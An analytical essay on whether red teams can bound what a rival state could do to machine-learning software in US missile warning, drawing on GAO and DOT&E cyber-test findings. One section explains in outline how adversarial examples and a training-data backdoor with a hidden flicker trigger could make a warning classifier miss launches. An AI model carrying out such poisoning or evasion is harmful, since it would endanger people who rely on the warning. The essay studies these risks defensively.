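# Can government red teams bound what a rival state could do to AI in missile warning?

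## Missile warning, red teams and what it means to bound an attack surface

Missile warning means detecting missile launches, tracking the missiles in flight and judging whether they amount to an attack. In the United States it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems the state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. The Space Force runs the main warning satellites and radars, and it has paid for machine-learning software to help sort their data. A rival state would have reason to fool or disable such software, and it could prepare for years in secret. A defender can look for the danger in advance by employing a red team, a group authorized to attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Red teams have limited time and means, and it is an open question how much a defender can learn from their results about an opponent with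 far more of both. The answer depends partly on what the defender wants to know.

### How missile warning works

Infrared sensors in orbit can detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. The United States launched the first satellite of its Defense Support Program for this purpose in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the last two left service in September 2026. It also reported that the program's sensors had detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions, so missiles had to be distinguished from other sources of heat. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, says that by the 1970s these satellites relied on automated recognition of infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter. A newer constellation, the Space-Based Infrared System, would probably give the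 first sign of an attack today.

Ground radars detect a missile later, once it has climbed high enough for their beams to reach it. Sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes from Russia, and sites in Massachusetts and California cover launches from submarines. Combat Forces Command, the branch of the Space Force that operates the warning sensors, accepted a new long-range radar in Alaska in December 2025.

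American practice requires independent kinds of sensor to check each other, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and radars detect echoes from its body, so a single fault or a patch of reflected sunlight should not produce a convincing false warning. The requirement probably protects better against false alarms than against missed launches, because a rival would have to deceive both kinds of sensor to fake an attack but might need to deceive only one to delay confirmation of a real one.

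People assess the missile warning data. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes crews of a warning squadron in Colorado who have seconds to analyze and report the tracks on their screens. In October 2024 one of these crews tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles during an Iranian attack. If the data point to an attack on the United States, officials join a series of conferences by secure link. In the early conferences they assess the warning, in later ones they confirm the launch and coordinate a response, and in the last they oversee the transmission of any nuclear order. In 1979 a training tape at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, set off a false warning that reached a threat assessment conference and went no further. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines.

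### Where machine learning comes in

The clearest public example of AI in missile warning is a filter for false tracks. A track is a series of detections that software has joined into the path of one object. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), written for Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, reports that personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month. There are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which works out at about five real events a month. The filter weighs dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and removes the tracks it rates as false before an operator sees them.

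In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. That is a good result, but Sodders does not give the number of real events in the trial. At the usual ratio, there would have been only about 80. Sodders also does not mention any track from an opponent trying to get a missile discarded. This omission matters because operators cannot correct the filter's mistake about a track they never see.

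The command expected to put the filter into operation by early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software for the same purpose that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024. Writing in November 2026, Agahi still qualifies the software's benefits with "if successful". Agahi also lists proposed uses of software, such as comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or looking for odd readings that indicate a broken sensor.

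A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving the data. It should be able to run with an analyst taking part, with a human only supervising, or automatically. The project covers missile defense broadly, and Peck does not link it to the nuclear warning chain. If similar software entered that chain, it would handle data from both kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology is meant to keep independent, so one flaw could distort both.

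Official policy limits the use of AI but does not rule it out. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also promised that people would stay involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Taken literally, that promise covers warning as well as launch. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Cotton's successor, Adm. Correll, has spoken of a "possibly existential advantage" for the nation that first harnesses AI responsibly for sensing, analysis and command and control. But Hays found that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

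Much of the information an outsider would need to judge the risk is secret. The Pentagon classifies the directives under which it certifies NC3 systems. Sodders names some of the features the false-track filter uses, but not the type of model or who can alter the operational logs behind it. Hays discusses the poisoning of AI training data as part of an imagined crisis with Russia. It would be hard to tell from public sources whether anyone has attacked a warning AI (a machine-learning component that helps detect, classify or assess possible missile attacks). The victim would have reason to classify the incident and the attacker to keep quiet, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that nobody has tried.

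### What a red team does

Hays recommends red-team exercises, adversarial stress testing and continuous verification as ways to build trust in AI in NC3. These methods are useful for answering different questions, though people often group them together. The false-track filter illustrates the differences.

Ordinary testing checks whether the filter works under expected conditions. In the trial on 100,000 tracks, for example, developers ran the filter on recorded cases and counted the errors. An audit compares a system with a list of requirements. An auditor might check that only named staff can change the training data and that the software logs every change. A formal proof shows mathematically that a property holds for every case within a stated range. A proof about the filter might show that changing the measured speed by less than 1% could not make the filter discard any launch on record.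 The proof would cover only that property of the filter's mathematical description, not whether the installed software matches the description.

A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as designing a launch that the filter would discard or getting into the computer that stores the training data. The team can choose its own route, combine weaknesses that an audit would list separately, and stop looking in any direction that seems unpromising. The outcome therefore depends on the team's skill, time and access, and on the rules it works under. A test that ends without a successful attack is called a clean result.

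### The attack surface of a warning AI

An attack surface is the sum of the points where an attacker can try to enter a system or extract data from it. This definition comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), its review of cyber tests on weapons under development. Even a system with no internet connection has an attack surface, since USB devices and discs can carry data into it.

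The attack surface of a warning AI is wider than that. It covers every input through which an attacker could affect the system, including the training data, the software suppliers and anything the sensors can observe. A state can supply inputs to an American warning system without access to its computers, by changing how its rockets burn or lighting a large fire on its own territory.

To see what an attacker might do with this, consider a simple classifier that labels each heat source as "launch" or "other". Developers collect thousands of past infrared recordings with the correct labels, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. A launch usually brightens fast and moves, while a forest fire stays in place and grows slowly. The trained model has a boundary somewhere between the two. Nobody specified that boundary, and it may depend on features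 that no analyst would think to check.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a model give a wrong output. A rival might shape a rocket's burn so that the recording falls just outside what the model labels a launch, although a human looking at the same data would recognize a missile. A rival could also design a harmless heat source that the model labels a launch.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted in software or a model, that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Someone with access to the training recordings could add a few hundred that contain a particular flicker and are all labeled "other". The model would perform normally on ordinary test recordings, because none of them contain the flicker. Years later, the state that planted the backdoor could build the flicker into its missiles so that the model would label them "other".

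A rival probably could not experiment on the American classifier itself, but it could build a stand-in model that imitates the classifier. It could train the stand-in on its own satellites' recordings of its own launches, then rehearse attacks in private. Attacks that fool one model sometimes fool another with a similar task. How often that would happen here depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the original, which is one reason stolen design documents or training data would be valuable.

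### Who the attacker is

The Pentagon sorts cyber attackers into four threat tiers. GAO tabulates them roughly as follows.

| Tier | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organized cyber capability, and knows nothing about the target network beyond open sources |
| Limited | Can find and attack easily accessible, unencrypted networks that run common operating systems, with publicly available tools and some strategic planning |
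| Moderate | Can use customized malware for wide-ranging intelligence collection, get into more isolated networks and in some cases cause limited effects on critical defense networks |
| Advanced | May conduct complex, long-term operations that combine several intelligence sources to reach high-value networks, and may develop detailed knowledge of the target for more damaging attacks |

A major nuclear power that targets missile warning belongs in the advanced tier. That tier's description sets a minimum but no maximum, so two attackers could both qualify even if one had ten times the staff and a decade's head start. The descriptions of all four tiers also concern intrusion into networks. They don't explain how to grade an attacker who works through the sensors, and who may need skill in rocketry more than skill in hacking.

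### Three things a bound could mean

In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new software for the ground system that processes its infrared satellite data. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* says the software's cyber defenses ensure that missile warning is "defended against the most sophisticated cyber-attacks". If evidence supported this claim, it would be a bound, a justified upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. But the claim could mean that no usable flaw exists, that an attack would be unlikely to succeed, or that an attack would require too many resources, and each of these would need different evidence.

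The claim that no usable flaw exists is the hardest to support. Hays describes NC3 certification in similar terms, as ensuring that a system performs exactly as intended and introduces no vulnerability into the nuclear chain. Evidence for such a claim has to cover every component and every possible input, which in practice means a formal proof or an exhaustive check. It also has to show that the system in the field is the same as the one that was proved or checked. GAO's general view is that "no system can be completely secure". Machine learning adds another difficulty because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a launch looks like in infrared data, and without one it is unclear what to prove. Narrower claims, such as the one about small changes in measured speed, are easier to support.

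A claim about probability allows for flaws that may exist and gives the chance that someone will exploit them. The figure means little until the defender specifies the attacker, the period and what counts as an attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evidence would be a record of many attempts and some reason to think that they resemble a real opponent's. A statistician could then use a run of failed attempts to calculate an upper limit on the chance of success. The resemblance is likely to be harder to establish than the record, since a rival that has rehearsed on a stand-in model will not pick its attack at random.

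The remaining possibility is to show that any successful attack would take more than a certain amount of money, skilled labor, time or access. The defender would need to know about the least demanding route, which may be one that nobody on the defending side has considered. A known attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than what that attack requires. To show that nothing less would work, the defender needs a survey of the alternatives and a reason to think the survey is complete. The estimate also needs a date, because tools get cheaper and an attacker can reuse work done for another target. Finally, the defender has to compare the estimate with what a rival would be willing to commit, which could be a great deal for a few minutes of American confusion at the start of a nuclear war.

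## The GAO review of weapon-system cyber tests, 2012 to 2017

Pentagon test teams attack new weapon systems before the military fields them, and most of their results stay secret. In October 2018, GAO published an unclassified account of the teams' findings from 2012 to 2017. The teams found flaws that could defeat a mission in nearly every system they tested, and they often used simple methods. These findings are strong evidence that the systems were weak, but it is harder to say what they imply about a test in which the attackers fail, because the account includes hardly any such tests.

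### Whose tests they were

At the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, GAO reviewed reports by the military's own test organizations. It did not attack any systems itself. The auditors chose different types of system, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems, with at least one program from each service. They also interviewed testers, outside experts, National Security Agency (NSA) officials and staff from nine large weapons programs.

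The findings come mainly from operational tests, which examine a nearly finished system under realistic conditions to help officials decide whether to field it. Programs can still fix flaws at that point, and may have fixed some of these weaknesses before the systems entered service.

To keep its report unclassified, GAO left some details vague and did not identify the test reports or name the systems, so an outsider cannot tell whether they included a missile-warning system. GAO also did not say how many programs "nearly all" covers, so an outsider cannot calculate a failure rate. The most vivid examples each come from one system, and GAO cautions against applying them to all weapons. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees these tests, reported in 2017 that they consistently uncovered mission-critical vulnerabilities. This gives the general finding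 some support, but the office was probably drawing on many of the same tests.

### How the teams got in

In one test, two people gained initial access to a system within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers could look up on the internet. One system restricted each user to certain functions but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in them and log in as the administrator. An auditor with a list of requirements might well have passed that system, because it did have access controls.

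Once inside, the teams could often move around and give themselves more privileges. One team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and disrupted the system to see how the operators would respond. Another displayed instructions on users' screens to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. A simple scan, among the first things most attackers would try, shut down parts of some systems, and testers had to stop one assessment for safety reasons after a scan.

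The defenders often failed to notice attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack that puts it out of action, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On another system, the intrusion alarm detected the team's activity, but the operators ignored it because it was always red. Even when operators noticed an attack, they could not always respond effectively. One group tried to block the intruders, who easily got around it, and another needed outside help to restore its system.

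These examples are a reason not to assume that people working with a warning AI would notice if someone had tampered with it, although missile warning crews may be more alert than these operators.

### Flaws the programs already knew about

The program offices already knew about some of the weaknesses. One team found that a program had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same flaws to take control again. Program officials said they had identified a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place. Another team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had reported.

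Contractor error is probably only part of the explanation. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing an update could take months because the system was complex. The military can update some deployed systems only when they return to particular locations. Secrecy also prevented the Pentagon officials who assessed vulnerabilities across weapon systems from telling one program about specific flaws they had found in another. Some experts said that designers could repeat a flawed design in new systems because they had not heard about the problems it caused elsewhere.

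It is unclear how common such failures to repair are. In January 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an audit of whether the military was acting on the flaws that cyber tests of weapons programs had found. *Termination of the Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (Gorman, 2020) ended it that October because of the pandemic. In 2020 the inspector general's office (DoD OIG) did complete a related audit of responses to red-team findings, and in June 2026 it still listed four of that audit's recommendations as open. One was for US Southern Command to rank the unfixed vulnerabilities in its red-team reports by risk and act immediately on the worst. The listing means that the office has not yet accepted the matter as settled, though the flaws themselves may have been fixed.

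An attacker can still exploit a flaw that testers have found until someone repairs it. In the meantime, a defender has to assume that a rival can do at least what the test team did.

### What the tests could not reach

GAO concluded that the vulnerabilities the Pentagon knows about are probably a small part of the total, mainly because testers had limited time. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system because outside events cut the test short. Pentagon officials said that a determined adversary could spend months or years on a system.

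Roughly, a team of five working all 41 hours would have put in 205 hours of labor. A rival that assigned ten people for three years, at 1,800 hours each per year, would put in 54,000 hours, more than 260 times as much. These team sizes are assumptions, and extra hours bring diminishing returns once the obvious routes have failed, but a major power could easily mount a larger effort than the test team did.

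The teams had so little time that they looked for the easiest or most effective way in and did not try to find every flaw. That is a sensible way to show that an attacker can break a system, but it leaves harder routes unexplored. The test director's office has noted that longer tests generally find more vulnerabilities. GAO gives no figures for the difference, so its claim about the undiscovered share is a judgment.

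According to the test reports, the teams also mostly imitated nascent to moderate attackers, which are weaker than the advanced tier that includes major nuclear powers.

Other limits came from the rules of each test:

- One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate networks, which the team was not allowed to attack. Parts of the system's networks and data were also proprietary, so the testers could not assess them fully.
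- Security concerns kept another team from using classified networks to attack a weapon.
- A team that worked in a laboratory had to simulate the system's communications with the outside.
- Tests generally did not target industrial control systems, which run equipment such as engines and fire suppression, or devices without an internet connection.
- Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests that GAO reviewed.

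Many of these limits keep testers from doing real harm, such as damaging a contractor's business network or exposing classified data. But a rival does not have to follow the same rules, and it could choose a route because testers had been unable to try it. A contractor's network might hold the training data for a warning AI, for example, and a test that excluded that network could miss an attacker who had altered the data before the model reached the military.

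### The program offices' objection

Many program officials, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment, told GAO that they believed their systems were secure because of the security controls they had applied. Officials from one Pentagon agency were confident in their systems but could offer only a list of controls, with no test results. Other officials said that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that trying to break into a system gives a better indication of its security.

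Officials from some programs that had been assessed questioned whether the tests were realistic. Officials from one program said the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and said it was unrealistic for a test team to rely on the program office to identify problem areas.

The test organizations and NSA officials dismissed these complaints. They replied that adversaries do not face a test team's limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers simulate moderate to advanced threats more closely.

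The program offices have a point about the effort an attack requires. If a team receives design documents on its first morning, the time it takes to gain control leaves out the time a rival would need to steal them. GAO does not say what the two-person team knew when it started, so "one day" may understate the effort of a real attack. But the objection is a weak defense of the systems, because a state with years to prepare could probably obtain much of the same information. There have long been reports of espionage against defense contractors.

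The access that program officials complained about also makes a failed attack more informative. A team that knows the design and still cannot get in gives the defender better evidence than one that spends its week working out what the system is. But nobody has established how much time such access saves. A full set of design documents might replace a month of work, or several years.

### Easy successes and clean results

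A successful attack is good evidence even when the test is limited. If two people can take control of a system in a day, a state that reaches the same starting point can do so too. More time, better tools and fewer rules would only help it. Any claim that such a system would resist a capable attacker for years is false, at least until someone repairs the flaws. However, a team that begins with physical access has not shown that anyone could do the same from abroad.

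The same limits make a clean result much less informative. If a team with moderate tools finds nothing in 41 hours, the system may be strong, the team may have needed another month, or the weakness may have been in a network it was not allowed to touch. The tests from 2012 to 2017 offer little help in choosing between these explanations because so few systems came through without serious flaws. To judge how much a clean result shows, researchers would need to know how many systems that passed were later broken by a longer or better-equipped attack, and GAO does not report this.

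One assessment found that a weapon system satisfactorily kept out remote users, meaning people with neither authorization nor physical access. The system did not keep out insiders or "near-siders", the Pentagon's term for unauthorized people who can physically reach a system, such as visitors touring a ship. If the team had tried only remote attacks, it might have reported that the defense succeeded. That finding would have been correct, but only for remote attackers.

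A longer time to break in would not necessarily be reassuring either. One Pentagon test official told GAO that this time is not a useful measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years on the task. Whether a password takes a few hours or a few days to break therefore makes no meaningful difference, according to the official. GAO included the nine-second password only to illustrate how easy access had been. The official is right about hours and days. Time would matter if a defender could show that even the fastest attack takes longer than a rival is prepared to spend, but a test that lasts a few weeks cannot show that.

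None of this is direct evidence about machine learning. GAO describes failures such as guessable passwords, unencrypted messages and unread logs, but reports no attack on a model. It lists spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts a false signal to mislead a receiver, and mentions radar receivers as a possible avenue of attack. Both are relevant to missile warning, but they do not show how often an adversarial example would fool a classifier. The ordinary computer flaws may matter more in practice, because an intruder who could change data inside a warning system could alter the model's output or the files it runs from, and might not need to fool the model.

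The results also cannot show how weak the warning systems now in service are. The tests covered weapons in development, and NC3 systems go through a separate certification that may be stricter. But the military fielded some older weapons before it began to emphasize such tests. GAO says that untested systems are not necessarily more or less secure than tested ones. The results are therefore a good reason to ask for test evidence about a warning system, though they don't reliably predict what that evidence would be.

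### What had changed by 2026

When the review came out, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department was "continuously strengthening" its cyber defenses, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The claim had some basis, since the department had issued or revised at least 15 relevant policies and guidance documents since 2014, and Congress had told it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. In a March 2021 follow-up, GAO found that the programs it examined had conducted or planned more cyber testing during development than past programs.

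Progress on contracts was slower. Three of the five programs in the 2021 review had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A contractor is responsible only for what the contract specifies. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on these requirements. The Army published its guidance in March 2022. Navy officials said in May 2026 that they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal year 2028, about ten years after the original review.

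GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programs were completing cyber assessments before key program events than a year earlier. Among programs on a fast-track route for prototypes, 4 of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. The fall from 25% to 21% is too small, in so few programs, to show a trend, but most of these programs were either leaving the tests until later than official guidance recommended or not planning them. Late tests leave less time and money for repairs. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, for example, plans two key cyber tests after production has started.

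GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not call for testers to be involved early. It also noted 2025 orders to cut the test director's civilian staff and reduce test oversight.

The table shows the cyber tests that GAO's 2026 assessment lists for several new missile-warning satellite programs. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through possible attacks without carrying them out.

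| Program | Tests completed | Tests planned at the time of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation infrared satellites, geosynchronous orbit | A tabletop exercise and four developmental cyber tests in 2025 | None listed |
| Next-generation infrared satellites, polar orbit | None listed | A test for known vulnerabilities and one with realistic attack techniques, both in 2026 |
| Medium-orbit warning and tracking satellites, first group | A tabletop exercise on the ground segment in January 2026 | Tests for known vulnerabilities in April and June 2026 |
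| Low-orbit tracking satellites, first group | A vulnerability assessment in August 2025 | An adversarial test in April 2026 and further tests after launch |
| Low-orbit tracking satellites, second group | Two tabletop exercises and a vulnerability assessment in 2025 | Further tests in late 2026 and early 2027 |

The program office for the geosynchronous satellites, which are meant to give the first warning of a missile attack, told GAO that its 2025 testing had produced "no significant findings". The satellites received authorization to operate that October. This is a clean result, or close to one, and better than a test team taking control of a system in a day.

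It is difficult to judge how much better this result is. For the 2018 review, the auditors read the test reports themselves, while this finding comes from the program office's description. GAO does not say how long the tests lasted, which tier of attacker the teams imitated, whether they could attack the contractors' networks, or what would have counted as significant. These were developmental tests, which come before the operational tests that exposed many flaws in earlier weapons. They also concerned the satellites, while a separate effort is modernizing the ground segment. Software that sorts tracks for operators on the ground could have serious flaws even if the satellites had none.

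## Longer Pentagon red-team campaigns, nuclear command networks and AI

Most tests in GAO's 2018 review lasted no more than a few weeks and concerned weapons still in development. The Pentagon also sends red teams against networks that its forces already use, and it has let some teams stay in them for months. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) organizes this work through its Cyber Assessment Program, which began in fiscal 2003 on the orders of Congress. The longer campaigns give red teams more of the time a rival state would have, but they do less to match a rival's tools, skills and freedom to cause damage.

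The program pays for red teams to attack during major exercises and for analysts to work out how the attacks would have affected the mission. It mainly assesses combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as nuclear deterrence. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* counted 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counted more than 70 in fiscal 2025. These totals include tabletop exercises, checks of physical security and trials of American offensive tools, so there were fewer red-team attacks on networks.

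### How a persistent cyber operation works

In an ordinary exercise or test, a red team has one to two weeks on the network. In a persistent cyber operation, the Pentagon's name for a longer campaign, it can stay for months. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The commands set objectives, and planners assign each red team to particular parts of the network. Intelligence about real attackers guides the choice of targets.
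2. The team studies the network quietly, looking for weaknesses and points of entry that a team in a hurry might miss.
3. Once inside, it gives itself more privileges and moves into other parts of the network.
4. It keeps its access until it chooses to act, as a state might wait for a crisis.
5. It hands the access to another red team, which plays the enemy in a major exercise.

With the handover, the exercise team doesn't have to spend its week or two getting in. It can start with the access a patient attacker would already have when a war began, so the exercise is more likely to show what an intruder could do to the mission.

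The early campaigns fell short of this. In fiscal 2021 the office funded campaigns at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators that DOT&E called the work more "part-time" than persistent. The next year it reorganized the campaigns around missions instead of regions, because a single mission can depend on networks at several commands. In fiscal 2023 three red teams took part in a campaign of about six months, working in several parts of the world and supporting exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command.

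A six-month campaign is 13 times as long as a two-week test. DOT&E says the extra time helps teams find "subtler and more pervasive vulnerabilities", which is plausible. But the detailed results are in classified reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the long campaign found many times more flaws than a short one or only a few more.

That comparison would be useful evidence about what an unlimited search would find. If a team found most of its flaws in the first two months and almost none in the last two, a defender would have some reason to think another year with the same methods would add little. If the flaws kept appearing at a steady rate, the defender would have to assume many remained. Even a falling rate would be evidence only about attackers with similar tools and skills.

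The campaigns are still few. In 2023 DOT&E expected that every command would eventually be eligible for one each year. The fiscal 2025 list has six campaigns, the same number as in fiscal 2022, and covers five of the eleven combatant commands and the Air Force. The teams may be getting more from each campaign, since DOT&E reports that in 2025 they used access gained at some commands to prepare attacks on others.

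### What extra time did not fix

DOT&E has known for years that its red teams are weaker than the attackers they imitate. ExecutiveGov reported the same gap in DOT&E's fiscal 2018 findings, which drew on more than 50 assessments. In fiscal 2021 the office compared intelligence on advanced attackers with what its teams could do. The most frequent shortcomings were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement and no plan for a whole campaign. The fiscal 2022 edition of *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* repeated the list. DOT&E expected persistent operations to reduce the shortage of time, and described the other shortcomings as separate gaps.

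Many military cyber operators left for private companies, which offered high salaries and remote work. By 2023 the red teams had lost many of their "journeyman and master-level operators", and DOT&E thought recovering from the loss would take many years and much more money. The office borrowed experts from national laboratories, universities and industry to fill some of the gap, but demand for them kept growing. A campaign can therefore run for six months with few people who know how to use the time as a major power would.

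The teams' tools also fell short. A 2023 project gave them a way to change their software's telltale signatures so that virus scanners would be less likely to recognize it, something an advanced attacker would do routinely. The office has also looked for software to automate routine work, partly because it cannot hire enough operators.

Exercise leaders seldom let a red team cause the damage a real attacker would, because a network failure could ruin the rest of the training. In 2021 DOT&E warned that this restriction gave commanders and troops a "false sense of confidence". In 2025, commands were allowing controlled, low-impact effects. Under such rules of engagement, a red team can show that it could have reached a system, but it is much harder to learn whether the people who depend on the system would notice the damage and carry on.

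Secrecy also limited the red teams. Intelligence agencies classify what they know about advanced attackers so highly that the teams cannot fully imitate those attackers, and may be leaving out the methods that worry the agencies most.

Through fiscal 2022, contracts with commercial cloud companies did not let the Pentagon independently test the companies' own infrastructure, even where that infrastructure held classified data. Newer contracts require such testing, and in June 2024 DOT&E issued a report on its assessment of Oracle's cloud. But in its 2025 review of weapons tests, DOT&E still listed networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers.

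The office concluded in 2022 that it had "limited data" with which to judge whether forces could sustain their missions against an advanced cyber adversary. The program therefore could not yet provide the kind of bound a missile-warning commander would want.

### When the red teams failed

The program has also produced some of the best public evidence that defenders can succeed. In fiscal 2022, at two or more commands, red teams could not penetrate the headquarters networks or move around in them even when they were given access. Because of that access, the result is stronger evidence of good security than a failed attack from outside. It also shows that the weaknesses described in GAO's review were not inevitable, since well-trained staff who had hardened their networks could stop a government red team.

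The result is harder to apply to a major power. DOT&E does not name the commands or say what access the teams received or how long they tried. The networks belonged to headquarters, but an attacker could also try subordinate units or suppliers. DOT&E says in the same report that defenses had improved against "low- and mid-level" threats, which may be the kind the teams could imitate.

Repeated assessment also seems to help. DOT&E wrote in 2023 that commands "almost always" did better the next time, because each assessment came with recommendations. Some parts of networks had become well defended after several rounds. Most commands had effective outer defenses, but teams that got past them generally succeeded. DOT&E also judged that a persistent adversary was highly likely to get through any outer defense eventually.

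In fiscal 2025 DOT&E observed that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. The obvious explanation is that defenses had improved. Another, which could also be true, is that the teams had become weaker after losing so many senior operators, and DOT&E followed the observation with a call for more red-team resources. Telling the two apart would require sending a team of known and constant skill against the same networks each year, or testing the current teams on an old network that nobody had improved.

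Defenders can also get better at the test without improving as much against a real attacker. Defenders on Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team attacks in 2025. The office welcomed this and credited a cyber defense team embedded with the ships, along with planned responses that the defenders circulated before each assessment. Those plans would also be useful in a war, but a rival would not give the crew advance notice to review them.

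The program increasingly holds cooperative events in which red teams and defenders share information and system owners repair flaws almost immediately. This is probably a good way to remove weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't measure well how a network would hold up against an attacker who shares nothing. A growing number of such events is therefore weak evidence of how strong the defense is.

### Nuclear command and missile-defense networks

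The networks that matter most for missile warning are among the hardest to test. DOT&E says the two main barriers to cyber assessments of NC3 are that the organizations running the systems lack the capacity to operate and test them at the same time, and that they are also modernizing them.

The first barrier is that there is no safe time for a missile-warning network to fail, so a red team would need spare equipment that could take over the mission before attacking it. In GAO's review, a simple scan was enough to shut down parts of some weapon systems. A similar accident on a warning network could interrupt the data from a radar or create a false track.

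Modernization leaves old and new equipment working together. A red team needs people who understand both, and the connections between them may contain weaknesses that neither has alone. Each replacement also changes the system, so a test that finds no weaknesses may apply only to a combination of equipment that no longer exists a year later.

In fiscal 2023 the program was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older NC3 systems. The copy would let red teams try attacks that would be too difficult on the live networks. Once its developers had validated it, defenders could also use it to test new protections and decide where to put sensors to detect intruders. Although DOT&E does not discuss this, testers can also reset a copy after each attack and try again, which could produce the record of many attempts needed to support a claim about probability.

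A failed attack on the copy is informative only if the copy reproduces the real network's weaknesses. The copy covers only some of the systems, and its developers can reproduce only the features they know about. They might miss a forgotten maintenance connection or an operator's habit of carrying files between machines. The office's account of its NC3 work in fiscal 2025 doesn't mention the copy, so it is unclear whether the copy came into use.

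Other work on NC3 has gone ahead. In 2022 the office met with 20 organizations to discuss how they had carried out security improvements Strategic Command had ordered, and reported many important improvements. These meetings were more like an audit than a red-team attack. During the Global Thunder exercise in 2025, assessors saw measurable progress in how Strategic Command combined data from several NC3 networks to decide whether its missions were at risk. The office planned to assess Space Force systems that support NC3 in fiscal 2026, which might bring its assessments closer to missile warning.

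In fiscal 2022, red teams also continued a persistent campaign on two Missile Defense Agency networks, one classified and one unclassified. Missile defense depends partly on warning sensors, but the agency uses these networks to develop the missile-defense system, not to operate it. An intruder on a development network might still steal designs or alter software before it reaches the field. However, a campaign on these networks cannot show how well the operational ones would resist an attack.

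In its fiscal 2023 defense legislation, Congress asked for more information about persistent operations on missile-defense systems and networks. DOT&E lists the resulting report by title, dated January 2024, and its *Executive Summary* for that fiscal year marks the requirement as complete. Neither entry includes findings or shows that a campaign on the operational networks took place. Strategic Command and the Missile Defense Agency were both on DOT&E's list of persistent campaigns for 2022. Neither is on the 2025 list, although Strategic Command had other kinds of assessment that year.

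### The 2025 staff cuts

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large reduction in the test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) told it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to keep only 30 civilian positions. Hegseth said he ordered the cuts because an internal review had found work that did not help get the best systems to troops quickly. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

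GAO reviewed the cuts in June 2026. The table shows its figures for authorized civilian positions in two parts of the office that matter for missile warning, and the total for all the areas GAO lists.

| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All listed areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

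Counts of the earlier staff differ. According to Breaking Defense, GAO also cited 126 civilian positions before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The reduction was severe by any of these counts, and by January 2026 the office had reversed only part of it.

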